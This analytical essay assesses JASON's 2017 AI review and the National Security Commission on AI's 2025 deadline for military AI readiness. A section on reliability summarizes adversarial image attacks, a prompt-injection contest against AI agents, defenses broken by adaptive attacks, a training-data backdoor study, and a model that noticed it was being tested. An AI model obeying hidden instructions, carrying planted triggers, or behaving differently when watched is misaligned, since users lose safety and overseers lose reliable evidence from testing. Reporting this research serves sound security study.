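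During training, a computer runs an input through the network, compares the output with the right answer and calculates an error, E. It then works backward through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. Each connection has a strength, or weight, w, which the computer changes by −η × ∂E/∂w. Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the network can often give the right answer for inputs that were not in its training data. Google's speech researchers had used such networks to cut the error rate on single words from 23 percent to 8 percent in two years.

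JASON's next premise was that this progress was specific to each domain. A network trained on animal photographs learned to name animals and nothing else. JASON cited the history of games as evidence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using modest chess knowledge and a huge amount of fast searching. A New York Times article that year predicted that when a computer could beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. AlphaGo later did so by combining neural networks with search and reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its score by trial and error, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general thinking.

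JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI to match the one in deep learning. It described general AI as a small research area with a high public profile, and thought deep learning might affect it only modestly. It believed the Department would do better to invest in fast-moving areas and in AI that helps people do their work.

This was a largely accurate description of 2016 but a weaker guide to the future, because JASON assumed that a field showing no signs of a leap was unlikely to make one. JASON's own history of AI contained a counterexample. Neural networks had been a backwater for years, until successes that JASON called "broad and unforeseen" made them the center of the field.

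JASON complained that the word "autonomy" mixed up free will with the ability to follow complicated rules, but it also mixed two abilities in its own definition of general AI: doing any intellectual task a person can, and sustaining long-term goals and intent. A machine could have one without the other. It might do most kinds of office work and still pursue only the goals that people give it. In that case, evidence that nobody was building machines with goals of their own would be little help in predicting how soon such a machine would arrive.

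### "At best uninformed"

JASON introduced general AI by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race and Elon Musk's that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. It wrote that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because the claims came from predictions about general AI and did not match the directions in which research was moving fastest.

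The review offered no survey of computer scientists to support this. Instead, it cited AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by a panel of 17 people. That panel had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", which is a narrower claim, because a danger can be real but decades away. The panel was also studying life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and left out military uses. One of its members, William Press, was a longtime member and former chair of JASON, so the two groups were not entirely separate.

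AI100 had gone further elsewhere, writing that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. A later IEEE Spectrum essay, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, described it as surprising that AI researchers themselves would call such machines impossible.

Dafoe and Russell had already objected in November 2016, before JASON published. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, answered one by Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel. They pointed out that one could warn about superintelligent AI without thinking it was close. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected it to take more than 25 years. The danger they described was that people would set loose a system better than themselves at pursuing objectives, perhaps after specifying those objectives wrongly, and then be unable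 to undo the result. This could happen without the machine becoming conscious or malevolent.

Russell had spoken to JASON in July 2016 about the prospects for general intelligence, so the group had met at least one well-informed computer scientist who had the worry. JASON's remark was about most computer scientists, and Russell's opinion doesn't show what most of them thought. Still, a reader of the review would not have learned that prominent researchers disagreed.

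Other writers strengthened the message when they reported it. The news site Motherboard headlined its story *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists wrote that a robot revolt was far off and might always remain fiction. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that officials considered such reports carefully when deciding what research to fund, while Aftergood called them "purely advisory". The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's future, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but he thought autonomous weapons, which don't require general AI, were the pressing issue.

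JASON's review credits the standard method of training networks to a 1986 paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, and its explanation of deep learning draws heavily on a textbook co-written by Yoshua Bengio. In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures don't prove that the risk is large, but nobody can reasonably call either man uninformed.

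### Learning without labels

The premise about labeled data was the first to fail. In one paragraph on networks for handling sequences, JASON described training a network by feeding it a sentence one word at a time, with the next word as the right answer, so that nobody had to label the text. After several words, the network would hold a representation of everything it had read so far, which could help it translate the sentence or answer questions about it. JASON discussed this method under the heading of small data sets, as one of several ways to manage when labels were scarce.

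Two years later, deep learning was a route to general abilities. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Without training on any of these tasks specifically, GPT-2 could translate and summarize a little and answer about 4 percent of a standard set of factual questions. The following year GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many weights, answered about 15 percent of the same kind of questions correctly, and about 30 percent when its prompt included some worked examples. Much of the gain came from scale, and OpenAI hadn't designed either model specifically to answer questions.

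In January 2021 OpenAI reported on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP matched a strong network from 2015 on ImageNet, the labeled collection behind many of the successes that JASON described, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled examples.

Labels were still useful, now for steering abilities that a model had already learned from unlabeled text. To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

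### One model, many tasks

The belief that AI advanced only one domain at a time lasted longer among experts. Near the end of 2018, about two months before GPT-2 appeared, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Grosz had chaired the committee that oversaw the AI100 study, and Stone had chaired the study's panel. They warned against assuming that a machine that could drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, because the two jobs required very different algorithms.

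In October 2024 a start-up called Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry, controlled by a network built on one of Google's models for images and language. The same month Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, described an experimental driving system built on another Google model, Gemini. Each team had to train its system further on its own kind of data, so neither had a machine that could do both jobs. But both had started from a general model, whereas Grosz and Stone had expected the two jobs to need separate methods from the ground up.

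The premise no longer describes the leading systems when the work is done on a computer. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 a single commercial model can interpret photographs, summarize reports and often finish a software job that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

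Whether these systems count as general AI depends on which half of JASON's definition one applies, and how strictly. They can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks, though not yet all of them, and people set most of the long-term goals they pursue. Either way, a reader who relied on JASON's argument would have expected far narrower machines ten years later.

JASON's advice to keep spending on general AI "modest" holds up better than the reasoning behind it. The new systems came out of mainstream deep learning, in which JASON had told the Department to invest. Several of the talks JASON heard on general AI covered other approaches, such as cognitive architectures, which are programs organized like the supposed parts of a human mind. More money for those would probably not have produced GPT-3. But DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly pursuing general AI in 2016, using deep learning. JASON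 treated general AI as a small specialty apart from the main research, which made it harder for officials to see that two of the leading laboratories did not separate them.

### What JASON saw coming

JASON was right that the boundary between AI and general AI would keep moving as AI succeeded. Its example was a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player. Software could already outline a person, estimate a pose and work out that the accordion belonged with the player, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by was going to tip the musician. That requires some idea of what people want and how they behave. JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would manage this too, given a data set that covered enough of human life.

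Commercial models can now hold that kind of discussion. They learned to do so from large quantities of text and images, much of it from the internet, which cover a good deal of human life. JASON was therefore right about what was needed, and its hedged guess about the tip bag was a better forecast than its general argument.

It also found that only large organizations, with big data sets and many graphics chips, would be able to do the most advanced research. It reported that researchers in 2016 sized their networks so that 8 to 16 chips could train them within two weeks. It estimated that training took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 chips and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is 38,000 times the top of JASON's range.

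JASON understood that this would take a lot of computing, because doubling the size of both the network and the data quadruples the computing needed. It also knew that networks became more accurate when data, network size and computing power grew together. It had most of what it needed to ask what a network using thousands of times more computing might be able to do, but it did not pursue the question.

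Its judgments about other methods were mixed. It listed rule-based systems and the capture of expert knowledge among the areas not about to advance rapidly, which was sounder than the Board's expectation that explicit, testable knowledge would arrive in the near term. It rated large probabilistic models as more promising, especially where data were scarce. One such program could learn a new handwritten character from a single example because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters are made of strokes. Large language models could later learn new tasks from a few examples without such built-in knowledge.

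JASON expected deep networks to become components of hybrid systems, which was partly correct. Today's AI agents use search engines, databases and ordinary programs, but a neural network usually determines when to use them, so its role is closer to the system's controller than to one of its components.

### Self-driving vehicles

JASON was more optimistic about self-driving vehicles in its summary than in its chapter on the Defense Department's needs. In the summary, it said that policy now limited these vehicles more than technology did. But in the chapter, it said that after millions of hours on the road, their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments", and that military ground vehicles would need "at least a decade of challenging work".

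In the more cautious chapter, JASON explained that a self-driving car has to tell new lane markings from old ones left by road workers, and needs a plan for snow, potholes, careless children and garbage cans blowing down the street. Each of these situations is only slightly unusual, but there are a great many of them. JASON thought a product that met 80 percent of a need might be good enough to sell, but many military uses would require the other 20 percent as well.

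Other panels were more hopeful. The Defense Science Board expected large numbers of partly self-driving cars by 2017, a forecast it had taken from the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. AI100 expected self-driving transport to be commonplace "soon".

The Board's expectation came true only if we count cars that drivers must constantly supervise. Tesla had been selling cars that could steer themselves on highways since 2015, but the driver had to keep watching the road. Mercedes-Benz did not offer American buyers a car that let them look away in a traffic jam until late 2023, and only on certain freeways in two states.

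Arizona offers a rough test of whether policy or technology held back self-driving cars. Its governor invited companies to try them out in 2015, and the state put few restrictions on them, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020. For those five years, the main limit must have been the technology or the company's confidence in it. Policy matters more now that the cars work. New York, for example, had still not opened its streets to commercial robotaxis in early 2026.

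By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, but its cars still had trouble with the kind of slightly unusual situation that JASON had in mind. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the same month many of them stalled in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

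Military vehicles have taken longer, as JASON expected. It suggested that the Army might settle for a convoy in which only the first truck had a driver, but wondered what would happen if a traffic light changed when only half the trucks had passed, or if the convoy had to reverse. In 2018 the Army hired a company to build almost exactly this, and soldiers tried out several dozen of the trucks, but the Army did not add the system to its regular fleet. In August 2025 it paid three companies to install their driving software on light infantry vehicles, and soldiers were due to test prototypes in 2026. The Marine Corps does have a missile launcher on a driverless truck, which marines steer by remote control or set to follow another vehicle.

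The decade that JASON specified ends in January 2027, and the Army is still working mainly with prototypes. Cost is one reason, along with technology. In 2025 the Army dropped its Robotic Combat Vehicle, partly because its leaders thought it was too expensive when an enemy could destroy it with a cheap drone. The Board's distinction between orderly commercial settings and war also applies, since Waymo maps its cities in detail beforehand and its cars can ask remote staff for advice. "At least a decade" was the most useful forecast in the review, because it was specific about the period, was supported by reasons and turned out to be about right.

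### Why neural networks are hard to engineer

The difficulties with cars were part of a wider problem. JASON considered deep learning weak on all the "ilities", engineers' nickname for reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar properties, including resistance to attack. It called this weakness a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

JASON's review used the computer scientist Mary Shaw's 1990 account of how engineering disciplines develop. Work begins as a craft practiced by talented individuals, then becomes a commercial activity that follows procedures found by trial and error. It becomes professional engineering only when a science explains why the procedures work. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

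Programmers can write and check the code that runs a neural network like any other software, but the weights are harder to check. Their values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processed that data, and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job may therefore agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on rare ones, and nobody can tell from the weights where they will disagree.

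JASON's main example was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers then calculated which tiny change to each pixel would do most to push the network toward another answer, and added those changes to the picture. The altered picture looked the same to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

JASON attributed this to the number of dimensions the network works in. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it is one point in a space of three million dimensions. Nobody can picture the shapes of the regions that the network labels "panda" and "gibbon", and JASON concluded that there would always be pockets where the network was wrong.

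Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues at Google, who created the panda example, gave a simpler explanation of how small changes add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change raises the total, which grows by ε × n × m, where m is the average size of the weights. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, too little to notice. With three million inputs, the same ε would raise the total by 21,000 times the average weight. An attacker can therefore shift the total more in a larger image without making the individual changes any more visible.

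### Proof, testing and attack since 2017

Engineers can now prove some things about neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved safety properties of small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Later tools handle much larger networks and can sometimes prove, for example, that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a particular image will alter the network's answer.

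But engineers can only prove a precise statement, such as "The answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1 percent." They can't prove that a network recognizes enemy trucks, because nobody can define mathematically every image that shows an enemy truck. The problem is worse for a language model, whose job may be anything a user can describe, so even with better tools engineers would have no specification to check it against.

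Networks have slowly become more resistant to the kind of attack used on the panda. In 2016 such attacks could defeat them almost every time. By 2024 the best network on a standard test with small images classified about 94 percent of normal pictures correctly, and 74 percent when an attacker could change them slightly. That is still a poor basis for identifying targets when the enemy can choose what the camera sees.

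Language models brought a new weakness, because an AI agent that reads emails and web pages as part of its work may obey instructions an attacker has hidden in them. In a public contest in the spring of 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 97 percent.

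Defenses have often done better in their designers' tests than against determined opponents. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the problem of hidden instructions, like that of scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

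An attacker can also tamper with the training data. In another study from October 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes planted a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes, so that a certain phrase made them produce gibberish. About 250 doctored documents were enough for every size they tried, up to 13 billion weights, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a mild fault, and the study did not show that the same number of documents could cause a more dangerous one. The result is still a concern for a military that buys models trained on the open internet.

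These findings support JASON's view that the weaknesses are inherent in deep networks and that more disciplined programming would not remove them. JASON was less clear about how useful a network could become despite these weaknesses. Waymo cannot prove that its cars are safe, but its researchers found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than would have been expected from human drivers on the same kinds of roads.

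Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, calculated in 2016 that a company's self-driving cars would need to go about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If the probability of a death in each mile is p, the chance of going n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. The US rate at the time was about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which gives the figure of 275 million.

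A taxi company can eventually collect those miles because the streets it drives on change slowly, but an army can't fight a war hundreds of times to gather statistics, and its enemy will change tactics after learning what fools the machines. JASON recognized part of this problem, warning that test data might not represent the real world and that some errors are far worse than others. It wanted testers to look for failures outside the behavior they expected.

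It also noted that most AI models need periodic retraining, and that the Department's way of buying equipment would have to allow for this. Retraining also raises the Board's problem of software that changes after testing. Testing is harder still when models can recognize that they are being tested, as some do. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

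JASON recommended making an unreliable network one part of a larger system, supervised by software that engineers can check. The Air Force and DARPA did something similar with the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2023 AI software flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, while conventional safety systems kept it within its limits and pilots on board could take over. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so frequent updates and careful testing can go together. But this was one aircraft with a specialist team, and the Department as a whole now has fewer people for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons to shrink from 94 staff to 46.

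## The National Security Commission on AI: the 2025 deadline and what it required

JASON had judged deep learning powerful but too unreliable for many military uses. Four years later, the Commission thought that much of AI was ready for use but that the Defense Department was unprepared to adopt it. The Commission wrote in its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) that many of AI's most important effects would come from applying existing algorithms, some more than a decade old. It found that the main obstacles were disorganized data, a shortage of skilled people and slow purchasing, and it wanted the Department to overcome them by 2025.

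### A strategy with draft laws attached

The commissioners approved the *Final Report* at a public meeting on March 1, 2021, after two years of work, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Its 16 chapters come with "Blueprints for Action" that set out each agency's steps. The online edition also has appendices with draft laws and a table of proposed spending. Federal News Network counted more than 100 recommendations. A member of Congress who agreed with a recommendation could often introduce the Commission's own text as a bill.

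The Commission gathered much of its evidence through discussions. In its preface it described hundreds of them, with soldiers, diplomats, ethicists, academics and entrepreneurs, among others, after which the commissioners reached a consensus. People who work in an organization usually know what slows it down, so this was a reasonable way to find the obstacles, but a weaker way to estimate how long the Department would need to remove them.

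NSCAI presented its recommendations as interlocking actions that the government had to take together. Eleven days later, in their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) wrote only that the actions would work best if taken together. This weaker claim was more realistic, since Congress was never likely to adopt more than 100 recommendations at once. Both claims make the strategy hard to test, because its supporters could blame any failure on the parts that the government left out.

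### What "AI-ready" meant

*AI and Warfare*, the third chapter of the Commission's final report, defines an AI-ready department in one sentence, as one whose "warfighters" have "baseline digital literacy" and the digital infrastructure and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations".

This standard applies to people and tools, so the military could meet it without any autonomous weapons, as long as ordinary soldiers and sailors could use AI throughout their work. Buying several excellent AI weapons would not be enough if only a few specialists knew how to use them.

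The definition has no numbers. The Commission did not specify how many people needed digital literacy, or what share of exercises had to involve AI before its use was "ubiquitous". It left such measures to the Department, which was supposed to set its own readiness goals by the end of 2021. The Commission therefore set the deadline before there was an agreed way to tell whether the military had met it. Leaving the measures to the Department made some sense, because a submarine crew and a supply depot need different tests, but an organization that sets its own tests may be tempted to make them easy.

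"By 2025" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the start of the year, 46 months after the report, or the end, 58 months after. Robert Work, the vice chair, told reporters at the Pentagon that April only that 2025 was "when we need to be" AI-ready (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The end of the year is the fairer reading because it gives the Department the benefit of the doubt.

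The Commission wanted the Department to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025, and to be AI-ready by the same year. In the draft, the Commission called the foundations prerequisites for readiness. The Department therefore needed most of them a year or two earlier, because soldiers would have had almost no time to train with them if they arrived only in late 2025. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, applied the 2025 deadline to the intelligence agencies too.

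### The foundations

The first foundation was a common digital infrastructure. The Commission had found that offices kept their data separate, left it disorganized or threw it away. Software updates and data-sharing agreements took months in the Department, compared with hours or days in industry.

Suppose a Navy team wanted software to predict when helicopter engines would fail. Under the Commission's plan, a department-wide catalog would help the team find maintenance records held by other units, if it had permission to see them. The team would work in a ready-made programming environment and use a shared marketplace to find existing models to adapt and computing time from approved cloud companies at prices already agreed. A stronger network would carry the finished program to bases, where standard interfaces would connect it to the equipment. Without these shared resources, every team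 has to build the same things itself. The Commission wanted new programs to follow the design from the start, and existing ones to work with it by 2025 wherever possible.

The Department's Joint AI Center (JAIC), which coordinated its AI efforts, was already building what it called the Joint Common Foundation. Work told reporters that the foundation had a lot in common with the Commission's idea, which was somewhat broader.

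The second foundation was a digitally literate workforce. The Commission wrote that most service members used their powerful computers only for slides, spreadsheets and email. It wanted the services to identify recruits with a talent for computational thinking, teach junior leaders to manage data and reason about probabilities, and create posts that required training in new technology.

Schmidt and colleagues called the shortage of talent the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025, but some of the Commission's remedies were slow. One was a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists. If its degree took the usual four years, an academy that opened in the fall of 2021 would have graduated its first class in mid-2025. A proposed Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, could have helped sooner because it would have organized technologists the government already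 employed.

The third foundation was faster acquisition, budgeting and oversight. The Commission pointed out that the Department's budget process had hardly changed since 1961. Officials decide what to buy years in advance, which suits an aircraft carrier better than software that may be out of date within months. The Commission wanted purchasing staff to make more use of the faster contracting methods Congress had already allowed. It also wanted a software team at each combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace.

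The commission had a working model for those teams in Striveworks, a small company that was already supplying the Army with groups of three to six people who went to units in the field and built AI tools for their immediate problems. The Air Force's refueling planner, Jigsaw, had succeeded in much the same way. But a department of nearly three million people can't necessarily copy in four years a method that works for a few teams.

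### The dates

The main deadlines for defense, together with the two research budgets, were these:

| Date | Step | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Set AI and digital readiness goals | Measures that leaders could use to hold each service to account |
| End of 2021 | Define a joint warfighting network architecture | The design of a secure network, open to all the services, for command, data and weapons |
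| 2025 | Put the foundations in place | Common infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster acquisition, budgeting and oversight |
| 2025 | Reach military AI readiness | AI in use throughout training, exercises and operations |
| 2025 | Spend $8 billion a year on defense AI research | About five times the level in 2021 |
| 2026 | Spend $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research | The result of doubling the budget every year |

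In the draft, the Commission expected the readiness goals to lead the armed forces to assess AI in their existing reviews of units' readiness to fight, which affect budgets and careers. The services would also look for gaps in their AI skills, use AI to predict when equipment needed maintenance, and include it in major wargames. Work gave reporters a slightly earlier date for the goals, the end of fiscal year 2021 on September 30.

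The network step called only for "defining" an architecture, which means designing it and agreeing on its standards. Building it would come later. The Commission said that information about a target usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a ship or aircraft that can attack. It hoped to replace this chain with a web in which many sensors feed many units at once and AI does some of the intermediate work.

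To carry out these changes, the Commission wanted a steering committee under three joint leaders: the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, the country's second-ranking military officer and the top deputy to the Director of National Intelligence. Congress had recently authorized a similar committee, but without anyone from the intelligence agencies. Robert Work said leadership from the top meant giving more resources to offices that followed the chosen direction and penalizing those that did not.

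### The money

Marine Corps Times (2021) reported the defense target as $8 billion a year for AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. The draft two months earlier had the same $8 billion target but gave no date or starting figure. To reach the target in four years, the budget would have to grow by about 52 percent a year ((8 ÷ 1.5)^(1/4) ≈ 1.52).

The commission wanted non-defense research funding to grow even faster, doubling each year to reach $32 billion in 2026. That implies a starting point of $1 billion in 2021, followed by yearly budgets of $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion, a total of $62 billion from 2022 to 2026. More than half of it would arrive in the last year, after the military was supposed to be AI-ready. The civilian money was therefore an investment in the longer competition with China and could have done little for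 the 2025 deadline.

Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They compared the $40 billion with the $10 billion Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, worth $96 billion in 2021. The $40 billion is apparently the sum of the two annual targets.

The Commission said little about how it arrived at $8 billion. Work said only that it should be enough to cover all the key areas of research. The Commission's target of spending at least 3.4 percent of the defense budget on science and technology of all kinds had a clearer basis. The Defense Science Board had previously proposed that share to match typical practice in private companies.

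Defense leaders expected flat or shrinking budgets, so the Commission told the Department to free up money by retiring older weapons poorly suited to a war fought with AI. It also wanted officials to evaluate an AI alternative before they paid for any new program. Older weapons have supporters in the services and in the congressional districts that build them, so a spending plan that depends on retiring them is likely to run late.

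### Forecasts about rivals and war

The deadlines rested on a prediction that the United States would lose its military advantage if it waited. In the draft, the Commission relayed a warning from senior military leaders that, on current trends, the armed forces "will" lose their technical superiority within five years. The Commission doubled that period and softened the prediction in the final executive summary, writing that the advantage "could be lost within the next decade" unless the forces adopted AI faster.

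The final version is less likely to be proved wrong but harder to check. The decade ends in March 2031. If the United States still has its advantage then, the Commission's supporters can reply that adoption sped up in time, or that the Commission said only that the advantage "could" be lost. Even if the advantage disappears, AI may not be the reason. In December 2021 a study from Harvard's Belfer Center declared that American military primacy was already over. For example, Chinese missiles could now sink US aircraft carriers that came too close to the mainland, which they could not do in 1996. Faster adoption of AI might help to defend a carrier, but China did not gain those missiles because the United States was slow to adopt AI.

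The Commission's forecast about China was also conditional. It wrote that China had the means and ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". It did not define leadership, and its members described China's position in 2021 in several ways. In their letter, Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. According to FedScoop, Schmidt and others on the Commission estimated that China was only a few years from overtaking the United States in technical capabilities.

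Work told Pentagon reporters that China was "a little bit ahead" in fielding applications at scale. Minutes later, an ABC News reporter prefaced a question by saying Work had put China "way ahead". The error was small, but it shows how easily a measured judgment about the pace of adoption can turn into an alarming one about the whole AI race.

In the draft, the Commission cited an article by Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, to support its statement that China was already a peer in some areas. Allison was also the lead author of the Belfer Center's study, so the study's gloomier judgment was not a fully independent check. In late 2026 American companies still have the strongest AI models, but the Commission's decade has more than four years left.

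The commission's broadest forecast was that AI would transform war in every domain, from undersea to outer space. This forecast has no date, and almost any use of AI at sea or in orbit would partly confirm it. A more informative forecast was that AI would mostly assist people for the foreseeable future, with commanders setting the aim and subordinates, human or machine, working out how to achieve it.

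The draft mentions Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenia as a sign that autonomous military capabilities were already spreading. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Some of the Israeli weapons could home in on radar signals by themselves, but people flew the Turkish drones from the ground. Like the later war in Ukraine, this war was better evidence that drones were spreading than that autonomy was.

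### General AI, "decades away"

The Commission was more cautious about predicting how fast AI's capabilities would improve. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, another part of its final report, it called the future of AI difficult to forecast. It said that five years earlier, few people would have predicted programs that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, citing OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It correctly expected no slowdown, because investment in AI was rising so fast.

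The Commission had noticed how well GPT-3 wrote, but did not reconsider whether AI was still narrow. It described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies", without common sense, and said they needed large amounts of labeled data and did not carry their skills over to related problems. That was close to JASON's view in 2017. But GPT-3 had learned from unlabeled text, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it, showed that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples. The Commission's own draft listed answering questions and writing computer code from a description among the things such systems could do.

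GPT-3 was less than a year old and often wrong, and many researchers shared the Commission's view of it as a clever text generator. The Commission's most confident statement about timing is harder to defend.

That statement is in the draft's passage headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The passage begins with three human abilities that AI lacked: learning without anyone labeling the right answers, applying skills from one task to another, and reasoning with a great deal of everyday knowledge. The Commission then described a disagreement over whether general AI would need specific breakthroughs or would come from gradual improvement in many skills. It thought either would require significant progress in several areas of research, and it expected the result to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. It considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way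 guaranteed", but said the United States should still work toward more humanlike systems.

The Commission gave no survey or calculation to support "decades", and in that passage it cited only two online articles listing companies that were working on general AI. "Decades" means at least two, so the earliest date consistent with it is about 2041. Within about five years, AI systems had largely gained two of the three missing abilities, learning without labels and applying skills across tasks. They may still lack something that general AI requires, but it would be hard to claim with such assurance now that it is decades away.

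Schmidt's circle changed its mind sooner than that. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, the Commission's private successor, published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the President on how to win a competition with China for general AI. It proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such programs would be unnecessary if general AI were safely decades away.

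The misjudgment did little to undermine the 2025 deadline, which depended on AI that already existed. Good data, trained people and fast purchasing are useful whichever kind of AI prevails. The misjudgment may have mattered more for research. In a table of priorities, the Commission wrote that more general AI would require "unlocking multiple mysteries of human learning and reasoning". AI companies later built much more general systems mainly by training larger networks on more data, although those mysteries remain unsolved.

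### Why 2025?

The Commission did not explain its choice of 2025 in the executive summary, the draft's chapters on defense or the chairs' letter. Work did not explain it in his opening remarks at the Pentagon either. He said that the government was not organized to win the competition and should have the foundations in place "by 2025". The draft introduces the date as "an ambitious goal" and immediately lists the foundations.

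Several things could have suggested the 2025 deadline. If the military was going to lose its superiority within five years, as its leaders had warned, preparations had to finish by about 2025. China's 2017 national plan for AI aimed at world leadership by 2030, with an intermediate milestone in 2025. ExecutiveGov also reported the Commission's concern that delays in the infrastructure would hold up other programs, including Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Department's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. These are reasons for wanting the foundations soon, but they don't show that the Department could finish in four years.

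To show that, the Commission would have had to estimate how long each part would take and work out which parts had to wait for others. The budget calendar alone was a serious constraint. In April 2021, according to Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's director, the Department was still revising its budget for fiscal year 2022 and developing its plan for 2023 to 2027. The first budget it could build around the *Final Report* from the beginning was therefore the one for 2023, which took effect in October 2022. That left 39 months until the end of 2025, the generous reading of the deadline. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote that the defense world was adopting the most advanced AI models only "very gradually".

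### The argument over urgency

The Commission's case for moving quickly began with a dilemma that Schmidt and Work borrowed from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and by the time they know enough, it is often too late. A government that waits for proof that AI will decide wars may not get it until it has lost one. This is a good argument for starting early on things that will be useful in any case, such as clean data and trained staff, but a weaker one for expensive commitments to particular weapons, where acting on poor information can waste years.

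VentureBeat quoted Andy Jassy, a commissioner who then ran Amazon's cloud computing business, as saying that nobody can "just flip a switch" to obtain these capabilities, because they take steady work over a long period. He meant this as a reason to begin at once, but it is also a reason to doubt the 2025 deadline, since the work may well take more than four years.

Even an unrealistic deadline can be useful, because large organizations put off changes that have no deadline, and a Secretary of Defense can ask subordinates every few months how close they are to a 2025 goal. According to Schmidt and Work, the commissioners from business were the most frustrated by slow progress because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Defense Daily reported that Schmidt, at a House hearing on March 12, blamed purchasing rules designed for large weapons, which he called "essentially antithetical"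 to making AI a priority. But companies can drop a failing product or reorganize a division without asking Congress, so the commissioners' business experience was an uncertain guide to what the Pentagon could do by a fixed date.

Groen welcomed the report and said the Department was moving in the right direction, with "a long ways to go". He did not dispute the 2025 deadline, but he warned that the hardest part of any transformation is changing an institution's habits, and that enthusiasts tend to talk about applications when they should be talking about networks and data.

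Opponents of autonomous weapons objected to the hurry. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters in January 2021 that the Commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment would only encourage arms races. After the final report came out, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a spokesman for the campaign, told the BBC that the report could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill.

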